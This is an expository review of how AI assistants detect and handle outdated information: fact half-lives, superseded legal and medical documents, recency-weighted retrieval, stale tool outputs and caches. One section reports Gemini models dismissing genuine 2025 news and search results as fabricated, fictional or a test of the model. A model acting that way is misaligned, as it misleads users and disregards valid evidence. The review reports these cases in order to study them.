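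Lower confidence can show when to search, though it doesn't supply the new answer. A system that consulted a newer copy of Wikipedia only when a change seemed at least 50% likely answered 20.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 19.6% for one that always consulted it. That difference is only about three questions, but the first system searched for fewer than half the questions, which is the more useful result. GPT-4, which Zhang and Choi tested for comparison, was far too cautious. It declined to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers hadn't changed.

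A later paper, *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024), examines whether a follow-up sentence shortens, lengthens or doesn't change the time for which the first sentence stays relevant. If somebody had replied to Dana that streaming was due the following month, an assistant should expect her claim to become outdated much sooner.

*STALE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents detect when their memories are no longer valid, has a model estimate the latest date on which a statement could still plausibly apply. If a user says something will last six weeks, the model calculates the end date. It uses common sense to estimate a date for an urgent deadline, and gives a date far in the future for a move to a new city. A stated end date is a better guide than any half-life. But many statements lapse before their latest plausible date, so an assistant that treated it as the expiry date would keep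 using them after they had lapsed.

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions rather than statements into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, or never. They also mark whether that time is steady, and call a question *non-stationary* if it isn't. For example, the country leading the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them, so the right class depends on when somebody asks.

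The dataset has 4,031 questions, of which 1,121 are non-stationary. Llama 3.3 labelled each question 13 times, and the most common label became the official one. When six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, their majority label matched the official one 76% of the time. A model's score on this test therefore partly measures how closely its answers match Llama 3.3's. The researchers also treated variation among a question's 13 labels as a sign that it was non-stationary, though the variation may only reflect Llama 3.3's uncertainty.

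Of the six models tested, Gemma 3 27B did best, choosing the official class for 52% of questions when the prompt included examples. It chose that class or a neighbouring one 79% of the time, which is often accurate enough. Dana's claim has a 2% chance of still holding if its half-life is one year and a 26% chance if its half-life is three years, but the assistant should check in both cases.

Models had more trouble when circumstances changed the rate. Piryani and colleagues paired each non-stationary question with two short descriptions of the situation, each calling for a different class. Gemma 3 27B chose the right class for 47% of questions with one description and 45% with the other, but for only 15% with both. If its two answers were independent, both would have been right about 21% of the time. The model seems to have often kept the same answer when the situation changed.

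### Replacement, amendment and addition

In the fourth step, the assistant has to find newer documents and work out how they affect the old one. A *replacement* ends the old statement completely. For example, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* replaced the Chevron doctrine. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, explains that a court may overrule a decision because the decision got the law wrong or because the court wants to change the law. In both cases, lawyers can no longer cite the old decision as "good law".

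An *amendment* invalidates only part of an old statement. Doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Ahmed and colleagues list this among the recommendations that later guidance withdrew or narrowed. The change applies to patients with normal pumping, so it doesn't by itself invalidate an old guideline's advice for patients with weakened hearts. An assistant that discarded the whole guideline could throw out advice that still holds.

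An *addition* leaves most of the old text correct. When the maintainers of Dana's library added streaming, a 2021 tutorial on its other functions still worked. The only statements the addition made false were those saying that something was missing or that a list was complete, such as "doesn't support streaming" or "there are three output modes".

When a guideline adds new treatments, it can also stop recommending old ones. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity revised its guidelines as new drugs became available. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that the 2024 version may no longer recommend a treatment that was appropriate under the 2018 version. An assistant therefore has to check whether the new guideline still recommends the old treatment, as well as what it recommends about the new drugs.

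A newer page can seem to replace an older one when it covers a slightly different question. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an old page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four Album of the Year wins, and a 2026 page lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins. The pages don't contradict each other, because Coyne and Ghenea are sound engineers and the newer page is about artists. The tie did end in February 2024, but the page about Swift isn't evidence of that. Before accepting a replacement, an assistant should check that both texts are about the same thing.

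### Finding the change in law and medicine

Models can miss what a document replaced even when they are given that document. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They excluded decisions in which the court only limited the earlier case or found that it didn't apply to the facts. They gave five models the full text of each later decision (median length about 17,600 words) and asked three kinds of question.

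| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which case or cases did this decision overrule? | 73% | 71% |
| Did this decision overrule that earlier case? (always yes) | 42% | 75% |
| Did the earlier case overrule this decision? (always no) | 100% | 100% |

The other three models did much worse on the first two questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the perfect scores on the last question that the models understand chronology but not the legal argument. But a model could also get a perfect score on that question by tending to answer no, and GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 true relationships in the second question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" more often, 131 times.

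Some of the errors would mislead a lawyer. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two earlier decisions, but one response listed only one of them, which would leave the other looking like good law. A response from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stated that a 1914 decision had overruled one from 1925, a mistake that a program could catch by comparing the years. GPT-5 also scored lower on the first question when the decisions were older. It scored 82% for decisions since 1954, 54% for 1882–1953 and 35% for 1810–1881, though the oldest group had only 17 pairs.

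An assistant usually has a harder job, because it starts with the old document and must first find the new one. The wording of its search can make the new one harder to find. In the PayPal case from Walters and colleagues, the assistant's only search included the name of Alex Chriss, the former CEO, which probably favoured pages from his time in office. A search for "PayPal CEO" with no name would have been a fairer check.

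Comparing an answer with its own citation could catch many such errors. When the researchers asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 citations attached to current answers. In another test, Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt each time a model opened a page, which corrected 41 of 157 failed checks. A long page may draw the model's attention away from the question, including its date.

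Guan and colleagues tested whether models recall which medical advice was current at what time. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy declined steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers suggest this is because the training data contains less about newer guidelines, as it does about other recent events.

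When asked about an older guideline by year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. An assistant that has to explain why a doctor chose a treatment in 2015 shouldn't rely on memory for the guidelines of the time.

Another test varied the year from 2000 to 2026 and checked whether the model agreed with the old and new recommendations under the guideline in force that year. A model that knew when the advice changed would switch at that year. GPT-5 did so in only 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no consistent pattern in 78%. The test is very strict because it requires a coherent pattern across 54 answers. According to the paper's description, the scoring also expects agreement with the old recommendation in every year before the update, including years before the older guideline existed. Still, the results give little reason to trust a model's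 memory for the date of a change, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models need that date to judge an old document.

Search tools helped only sometimes. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on historical ones. Another lowered its accuracy on current guidelines to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. They attribute the error to conflict between the sources.

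### When a model distrusts newer evidence

An assistant can also follow these steps while assuming the wrong current date, and so reject a correct update. In April 2025, a user on Google's developer forum described this in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. In its reasoning, the model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's computer. When the user asked about this, the model apologised but then said 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

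Gemini 3, released that November, had similar trouble. In its dispute with Andrej Karpathy, it also dismissed news articles and images from 2025 as fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter article, reports that the model's reasoning treated a nonfiction article about recent events as "a purely fictional scenario". An editor who assumed an article was fiction would have little reason to check its facts.

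Access to search didn't fully solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post with examples from February 2026, reports that Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War, but only after its reasoning had suggested that the search results came from an "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it decided that the results were simulated and that somebody was testing it. The author says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main harm was wasted processing. These are anecdotes about one company's models and don't show how often the error occurs. Simon Willison's example of Claude 4.6 and the US president suggests that other companies' models can have the same problem.

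van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured where models place the present. One of their tests simply asks for the current year. The other gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and looks at the next word. A model that favours "was" or "were" treats the year as past, while "is", "are" or "will" suggests the present or future. The first year for which present and future verbs outweigh past ones is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models that had been through only the first stage of training, it differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

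The researchers then put a different current year in the system prompt. OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained to use such a prompt, repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Results varied among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year when asked, and the year implied by its verbs matched it 53% of the time. A model can therefore give today's date correctly and still write about last year's events as if they were in the future.

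Supplying the date may still help. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, so most required a much larger jump than the year or two an assistant has to bridge. The test also looks at a single verb, while *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* found that adding a date often got models to give the newer of two facts they had learned. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether a mismatch in verb tense makes a model reject new evidence, so the link to Gemini's behaviour is only a plausible guess.

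A model could reduce this error by applying the half-life formula to its own memory, as Zhang and Choi's method does in a more general form. By February 2026, Gemini 3's training data was more than a year old. For facts with a half-life of two years, about a third of those in its memory would have expired. It should therefore have predicted that many search results would contradict its memory.

Some suspicion of surprising pages is still useful. A commenter on the February post wondered whether Gemini's distrust came from training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. An assistant can keep that defence without treating every later date as a trick. It should take today's date from the system, then check whether independent sources report the change and whether changes of that kind happen. The appointment of a new chief executive or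 the addition of a feature to a software library is clearly a kind of change that happens, even if the model has never encountered that particular one.

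## Ranking search results by date and validity

An assistant can judge only the documents its search software returns. If a search returns Dana's post but not the release note, the assistant has to notice the gap and search again. Better ranking could prevent this, but software that ranks by meaning alone is unlikely to distinguish an old version from a new one.

Semantic search compares embeddings, the numbers that represent each text's meaning. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions share their subject and nearly all their words, so a question about the time limit is almost equally similar to both.

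Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models picked the text with the right numerical detail 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, where they scored 62%, and did no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

Similarity search can match conflicting versions of a rule if they share wording. *Policy Central* (2026), an audit of police policies, found that a rule with a 20-hour minimum and another with a 16-hour minimum were each other's closest match, but their similarity doesn't show which one is in force. The audit's search also missed conflicts between rules with different wording. One rule bans narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs, yet neither was among the other's 20 closest matches. A search for a rule's replacement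 can therefore fail if the new rule is worded differently.

### Adding points for recent documents

The simplest remedy is to add a recency term to each document's relevance score. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, do this in a system called TempRALM:

time score = w ÷ (question date − document date)

Here w sets the weight given to time. The software rescales the time scores to the same average and spread as the relevance scores, then adds the two. It excludes any document dated after the question. It also fetches more passages than the model needs, so that it has enough candidates to rerank using the time score.

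To test this, the researchers turned a table of tennis results into about 50,000 short passages. They asked each of 128 questions about 2019 matches twice, once with a 2019 date and once with a 2020 date. The 2019 match was the right answer both times. Without the time score, accuracy fell from 76.9% with the 2019 date to 41.7% with the 2020 date, because the search had relied on matching the year in the question to the year in the passage. With the time score, accuracy was 77.8% with the 2019 date and 72.7% with the 2020 date. The test suits the method because the right answer is always the latest match before the question's date.

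Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a half-life instead:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age ÷ h)

The last term has the same form as the earlier estimate of whether a fact still holds, but here it only adds points to a ranking. Suppose α is 0.7, h is two years, and a search in December 2026 returns three documents about streaming in Dana's library. The similarities are invented.

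| Document | Age | Similarity | Recency | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana's post, March 2021 | 5.75 years | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Release note, June 2023 | 3.5 years | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Post repeating Dana's claim, December 2025 | 1 year | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts Dana's post first and the release note last. Adding the recency term moves the release note just ahead of Dana's post, but it also puts the 2025 post first, which is wrong. No choice of α or h would put the release note first, because the 2025 post is both newer and more similar to the question.

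A score for the reliability of the source could help. Xu's system, SmartVector, gives similarity a weight of 0.35, recency 0.25, confidence in the source 0.25 and links to other documents 0.15. Confidence starts at 0.85 for technical documentation and 0.30 for chat messages. If we treat forum posts like chat and leave out the links, the release note scores 0.57 and the 2025 post 0.55, so the right document ranks first. But SmartVector also reduces confidence as a document ages, so age lowers the release note's score twice. With the same two-year half-life for confidence, the release note drops to 0.42 and the 2025 post only to 0.52, which puts the post first.

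Confidence didn't help in Xu's own test either. The test used 60 invented policy topics, each with four versions, and recent but false chat rumours about some of them. Ranking by similarity alone put the right document first for 31.2% of questions, and adding recency raised this to 66.7%. The full system put the right document first for 61.7%, or 66.7% with confidence removed. Xu attributes this to the most trusted documents often being older. The test was small and synthetic, so its results are better evidence about this formula than about source reliability in general.

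### When the newest document never reaches the ranking

Many systems first select the documents most similar to the question and only then consider dates. Grofsky shows how this can fail, using 4,500 descriptions of software security flaws and five questions, such as one asking for the latest flaws that let attackers tamper with database commands. For four of the five questions, the newest relevant description was not among the 50 most similar, so sorting those 50 by date could not find it.

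Scoring all 4,500 descriptions with a 14-day half-life put the newest relevant one in the top ten for two questions when α was 0.7 and for three when α was 0.3, the stronger recency setting. But the share of relevant descriptions in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 68% with the stronger setting. That setting also couldn't bring a very poor match into the top ten. For one question, it moved the newest relevant description from 2,173rd by similarity to 104th.

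Five questions are too few to establish how often this happens. It happens because scoring documents by date can't bring back one that the first selection left out. A developer could run a separate search limited to recent months and add its results to the candidates before ranking them.

The best settings also differ between collections. In a log of 849,579 computer logons and logoffs, an α of 0.7 and a half-life of 14 days never brought the newest event into the top ten. An α of 0.3 and a half-life of three days did so for both test questions.

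### Re-rankers that can read a date

Some re-rankers are language models that read the question and the candidate passages, so they could in principle use a written date. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on this. It matched facts that have start and end dates in Wikidata, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Juventus to Al Nassr, with old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. Each of the 7,316 questions came with one passage containing the current answer and 50 wrong passages. Some of the wrong passages were outdated, and others came from a current page but didn't answer the question. Every question and passage included its date.

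The main measure was mean average precision. With one right passage per question, this is the average of 1 ÷ the right passage's rank, expressed out of 100. A re-ranker that always put the right passage first would score 100, and one that always put it second would score 50. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the strongest model overall, scored 66.3 when questions explicitly asked for the latest fact and 58.5 when the present tense was the only clue.

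Of the wrong passages that the re-rankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated, depending on the re-ranker. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards older passages with more detail. However, the percentage also depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, so it doesn't prove a preference by itself.

A re-ranker based on GPT-4o put the right passage in the top five for 99% of the explicit questions, but scored only 49.5 because the passage was often not first. An assistant that reads five passages would usually get the current one along with outdated ones, and the model writing the answer would still have to choose between them.

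An and colleagues also tested ways to improve Qwen3-Reranker-8B. For comparison, they took ordinary questions whose answers don't change and gave the questions and passages random dates.

| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM's time score | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Instruction that did best on changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction that did best on unchanging facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

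TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts and lost 21 on unchanging ones. Its time score moved passages up or down even when their dates were meaningless. Ouyang and colleagues' decay had a similar drawback, since it removed current pages as well as outdated ones.

An automated search produced the instructions. A language model criticised the re-ranker's mistakes and rewrote its instruction, and the software then combined instructions that did well on different kinds of question. The best instruction for questions about changing facts beat TempRALM's time score, with almost no loss on questions about unchanging facts. This suggests the re-ranker could already use dates selectively but needed instructions on when they mattered. However, the Wikipedia passages all had accurate, visible dates, which much of the web lacks.

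A ranking formula can also weigh dates differently depending on the question. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a search system for scientific papers that gives recency more weight when a topic is still developing and gives older work more weight when a question is about the foundations of a field.

### Matching the period in the question

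A recency bonus makes search results worse when the question is about the past. Xu's test included questions about what a policy was on a particular past date. The version that ranked documents by similarity alone answered 1.7% of these correctly, compared with 71.7% for a version that also compared that date with each document's dates.

Searching by meaning offers little help in ranking results by date and validity. *TEMPS* (2026) gives the example of a question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017, where two passages seem relevant but only one covers the right years. Ordinary similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can't represent one-way relations, such as a day falling within a year. The system in *TEMPS* adds separate information about time to an existing search engine without retraining it.

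*TimelyRAG* compares the time in the question with the validity interval of a clause in the document:

distance = 0 if the time falls inside the interval; otherwise, the time to its nearest end

Suppose a shop had a 30-day return policy from January 2022 to June 2024 and has had a 60-day policy since July 2024. A customer who bought something in March 2023 asks how long they had to return it. The 30-day policy has a distance of zero, while the 60-day policy has a distance of about 16 months. For a purchase made today, the 60-day policy has a distance of zero.

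The full method adds smaller terms that use the dates on which the user asked the question and the system stored the document. It rescales the total distance to a value z between 0 and 1 for the current candidates, then calculates

score = (1 − a) × similarity + a × e^(−γz)

γ sets how sharply the score falls with distance, and a sets how much weight time gets. The system raises a when the question contains a specific date. If a document gives no validity period, the system uses the date it stored the document instead.

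The researchers tested the method on 12,000 generated questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the right documents nearer the top. Their method raised the score of a keyword search from 0.209 to 0.282, while a strict date filter lowered it to 0.168. One possible reason is that old rules can still apply to some people. In one of the paper's examples, students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules, so filtering out those rules would remove the right answer for them.

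Filtering with the correct dates for every question raised the score only to 0.332, which suggests that the search often failed to find any version of the right policy. But *TimelyRAG* needed fewer candidates than Grofsky's collection would have required. Ranking quality improved when the first selection grew from 10 documents to 50, and hardly changed beyond that. Successive versions of a policy share most of their text, so a search that finds one is likely to find the others.

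This approach also requires the system to have kept the old versions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) discusses Article 6, a legal provision whose current text includes housing. If the collection holds only that text, the system will retrieve today's wording for a question about the law in 1999, however good the ranking is.

### Recording how versions follow one another

For software manuals and other documents with numbered versions, a system can record the order of the versions instead of working it out from dates. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) does this with a graph, a set of items joined by links. The graph has five levels: categories, documents, versions, passages and changes.

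A language model reads each document's title and version number, and the software groups versions of the same document and puts them in order. The software then takes changes from published change logs, or compares neighbouring versions line by line and has the model describe the differences. When a user asks a question, the model decides whether it is about a version's content, the list of versions or a change. The software then searches only the right version or looks up the change directly.

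On 100 questions about software documentation, this graph-based system answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. The difference was largest on 20 questions about the versions themselves, such as which ones exist, where the system answered all correctly and ordinary retrieval answered 35%. On another 20 questions about the content of a particular version, such as the status of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, the system again answered all correctly, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval. The system answered 6 of 10 questions about changes that it had to find by comparing versions. With Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, its overall accuracy fell to 55%, partly because this model often misjudged the type of question.

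A version number can matter more than today's date. A company that still runs a 2022 release of Dana's library has no streaming, even in December 2026. The assistant should find out which version the user has before relying on the newest documentation.

Huwiler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't match calendar dates to versions, so it couldn't answer a question about which features arrived in the third quarter of 2023. It also needs documents that clearly state their version near the beginning. Dana's post doesn't name a version, so the graph would have no obvious place for it.

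### Storing facts instead of documents

A document can contain some statements that still hold and others that have expired. NuggetIndex, the system by Zerhoudi and colleagues, therefore splits documents into single facts and stores each with a validity interval. It estimates the interval as follows:

1. The start is a date in the text, such as "since 2019", or the document's date if the text gives none.
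2. The end is a date in the text. Without one, the interval stays open.
3. If the source has a revision history, the interval ends when the sentence disappears from the page.
4. If a conflicting fact has a later start and at least two sources, the older fact ends when the newer one starts.

The system marks each fact as active, deprecated or contested. Before ranking, it removes deprecated facts and those whose validity interval doesn't include the question date. It can keep contested facts and present them to the model as disputed.

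These rules would be too cautious for Dana's library. Her post and the release note make conflicting claims, each with one source, so the system would mark both as contested. Requiring three sources to settle a dispute, as the system does, is sensible for rumours, but the maintainers need to announce a feature only once. The 2025 post could also count as a second source for Dana's claim. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds assume independent sources and could fail when people repeat each other.

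The team tested the system on questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia. With ordinary retrieval, 84.0% of the facts in the answers were valid at the question date, and 16.1% of the answers contained conflicting facts. With the system, those figures were 93.1% and 7.2%. The paper reports no loss of recall, the share of needed facts that the search finds, but its results table shows recall falling from 49.7% to 34.3%.

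Filtering whole documents by date did far worse. When the team kept only documents dated within 180 days of the question date, recall fell to 0.2%. This filter removes documents written years earlier, even when they contain the right fact.

End dates were the hardest part to extract. The system got the start date right to within 30 days for 87% of facts, but detected only 67% of endings. The end dates it did find were right 96% of the time. If a fact expires and nobody writes that it has, the system may keep it active indefinitely.

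### Missing and misleading dates

All these methods depend on dates, which many pages lack. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions involving time, lists missing and unreliable timestamps among the causes of failed searches. Even the scientific papers in the LongEval-Sci study had too few usable "created" and "updated" dates, so the search system relied mainly on publication dates. The re-ranker by Ahmed and colleagues lost nearly all its benefit without dates.

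Software still has to rank undated pages somehow. In one of their baselines, Hu and colleagues multiply a document's relevance by

2^(−(age in years)²)

and give undated documents the average weight of the dated ones. In the streaming example, the 2025 post has a weight of 0.5 and the release note, at 3.5 years, about 0.0002. If Dana's post had lost its date, it would get the average of the two, about 0.25. That is more than a thousand times the weight of the release note, so an old page could rise in the ranking simply by losing its date. Giving undated pages the lowest weight would avoid this, but would bury current pages that happen to have no date.

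Other pages have a date that is too recent. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, point out that correcting a typo can reset a page's "last updated" date even though the substance hasn't changed. They tested how invented dates affect re-ranking by seven older language models, including GPT-4o. Each model ranked 100 passages, then ranked them again after the researchers gave every passage a publication date, from the oldest for the highest-ranked passage to the newest for the lowest.

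The passages in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places. Some of the shift may be random, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made it look newer. In *FRESCO*, by contrast, re-rankers often kept outdated passages above current ones. Re-rankers seem to respond to dates, but not reliably when dates matter.

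An assistant's own software can cause the same problem. If it rereads an old file and records today's date, a rule that prefers the newest record will favour the old text. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) examines this problem.

Old text on a new page is harder to detect, because the page's date is correct. *GVD* (2026) describes a system that groups versions and near-copies of documents using several tests, including whether each text implies the other. On 300 labelled pairs, it scored 0.971 on a scale that penalises both missed matches and false ones, compared with 0.704 for the best general-purpose embedding method. The system works on whole documents, so a forum post that rewords a single remark may be harder to match.

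If software did match the 2025 post to Dana's, it could treat the two as one source and date the claim from March 2021. The 2025 post's score in the worked example would then fall from 0.80 to 0.63, and the release note would rank first with 0.66. But this rule would be wrong for a health agency that reviews its advice and republishes it unchanged, because the new date would be evidence that the advice still holds.

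## Tool outputs, cached pages and saved memories

Text can be current when software fetches it but outdated by the time an assistant uses it. Early in a long session, an assistant may read that a warehouse has 12 units of a product, and customers may buy them all within the hour. A search service may return a copy of a page it saved yesterday. A note from last year may name the city where the user lived then.

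*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) defines a *freshness error* as an answer that is wrong now but was right when the system last read its data. Reading the data more often can prevent such errors, but it can't fix an answer that was never right. To tell the two kinds of error apart, *ChurnBench* simulates a company's licences, users, prices and contracts and logs every change.

One test system refreshed its copies of user and licence records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. On 180 questions asked 28 days after it made the first copies, it made 4 errors from outdated data, all about prices. With refreshing turned off, it made 45. The contract copies were nearly a month old but caused none of these errors, because contracts rarely changed. The risk that a copy is outdated depends on the time between refreshes multiplied by how often the data changes. If a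 price changes every 70 days on average and the system rereads it weekly, the copy is 3.5 days old on average and has about a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Text without a clock

Tool outputs usually enter the conversation as plain text. By default, agents (assistants that work through a task in a series of tool calls) get no information about how much time passes between messages (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*). A model also does no computing while it waits for the user, so it can't tell a ten-second pause from a ten-day one. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) notes that a model could at most use the length of its text to estimate how long its own writing takes.

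Memory software can lose dates too. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found that Mem0, a memory system for agents, returns no validity date with a memory. Graphiti, a similar system, records when a fact stopped being true, but its default search doesn't use that record.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example from a shop's software. An agent reads in a file that orders of 100 or more ship free, and then somebody edits the file to lower the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify, because the conversation still contains the old number.

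The test used 40 tasks in which the agent read a file containing an altered fact, and the software restored the original immediately afterwards. The table shows how many tasks each model got right with different kinds of help.

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required look at the exact changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
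| Automatic refresh of the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert helped mainly when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

The automatic refresh links each piece of text in the conversation to the file it came from. After a small edit it corrects the text in place, and after a larger one it removes the text and makes the agent read the file again. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a milder version that labels a file's processed contents as stale until the software refreshes them. The perfect scores come from a small, artificial test. The prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool, and it doesn't revise plans or summaries the agent already based on the old text.

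### Whether agents notice elapsed time

Without such software, an agent has to decide when to repeat a tool call. Cheng and colleagues compared these decisions with people's preferences. They built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, such as airline baggage rules and stock prices. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result could answer if that result is still accurate.

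Every conversation came in three versions with different gaps before the last question. For stock prices the gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours, and for baggage rules 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples on which people clearly agreed and scored the models as follows:

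score = ½ × (share of repeat calls where people wanted one + share of direct answers where people wanted none)

A model that always repeats the tool call, or never does, scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models made more calls, whether or not people wanted them. Stating the elapsed time ("2 minutes passed") added at most a few points.

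The models seemed to judge age by the number of messages, since they repeated calls more often in longer conversations even when the time gaps were similar. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder that time passes had little effect, while detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. Training five small models on 50 of the scenarios greatly improved their results on the other 26.

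These scores measure agreement with the preferences of people who didn't know whether the information had really changed, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated cities where traffic, weather and opening hours can change while the agent plans a trip or a dinner. On 149 tasks, the average success rate was 19.1% when nothing changed, 5.7% when relevant conditions changed, and 4.0% when unrelated conditions changed as well.

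The agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. In about a third of the runs where an agent had looked up something that later changed, it never checked again. For three of the models, the researchers also tried supplying every relevant update. These models succeeded in 21.9% of the unchanging tasks. In the changing tasks, they succeeded in 16.3% with the updates supplied and 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves. Most of the drop therefore came from failing to look for updates, though the tasks were clearly hard for these models even when nothing in the city changed.

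### How long a saved page lasts

Search systems often reuse stored results to save time and money, but how long they should reuse a result varies. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks and a sensor reading for only seconds.

Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated such limits from real pages. They sorted 8,072 queries into five classes, fetched the top search results, and fetched them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days. From the share of pages whose main text had changed, they fitted a half-life for each class except the fastest, for which they assumed 30 seconds. Their simpler system estimates the risk of reusing a saved answer as

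risk = 1 − 2^(−1.5 × age ÷ half-life)

and reuses the answer only if the risk is at most 10%. The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin for answers, which combine several pages. The limits in the third column follow from this formula.

| Class | Half-life of pages | Longest reuse of an answer | Page changes that would make the answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeless, such as historical facts | 22 days | 2.2 days | 4.5% |
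| Slow, such as company policies | 16 days | 1.6 days | 20.8% |
| Medium, such as financial news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 20.2% |
| Fast, such as live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 33.3% |
| Real-time, such as traffic | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never reused | 67.0% |

The 22-day half-life for historical facts measures how quickly the pages change, not how quickly the facts expire. Pages change for many reasons, such as a new banner or view count. For the last column, a small language model judged 396 changed pages and classified only 34.3% of the changes as making the saved answer wrong. In a separate test on 250 queries, 17.2% of page changes led to a wrong answer. A changed page is therefore a reason to check an answer again, but only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

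When a saved answer is too old, the system can still reuse the list of pages and fetch their current text, so it skips the search but still has to read the pages. After 24 hours, this approach avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of its reuses relied on a page that had changed. A system with fixed expiry times avoided 72% of searches, with an error rate of 14.9%. A learned model avoided 97%, with an error rate of 0.1%, but it transferred poorly to other kinds of questions. On questions about changes in Wikipedia, 29.2% of the answers it reused were wrong, and on daily news questions it reused almost nothing.

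It would take less work to ask a site whether its page has changed since the last visit. Web servers have a standard "not modified" reply, but only 6 of the 53 that Mansoor and colleagues queried used it. The others sent the whole page again.

### Memories that retire old facts

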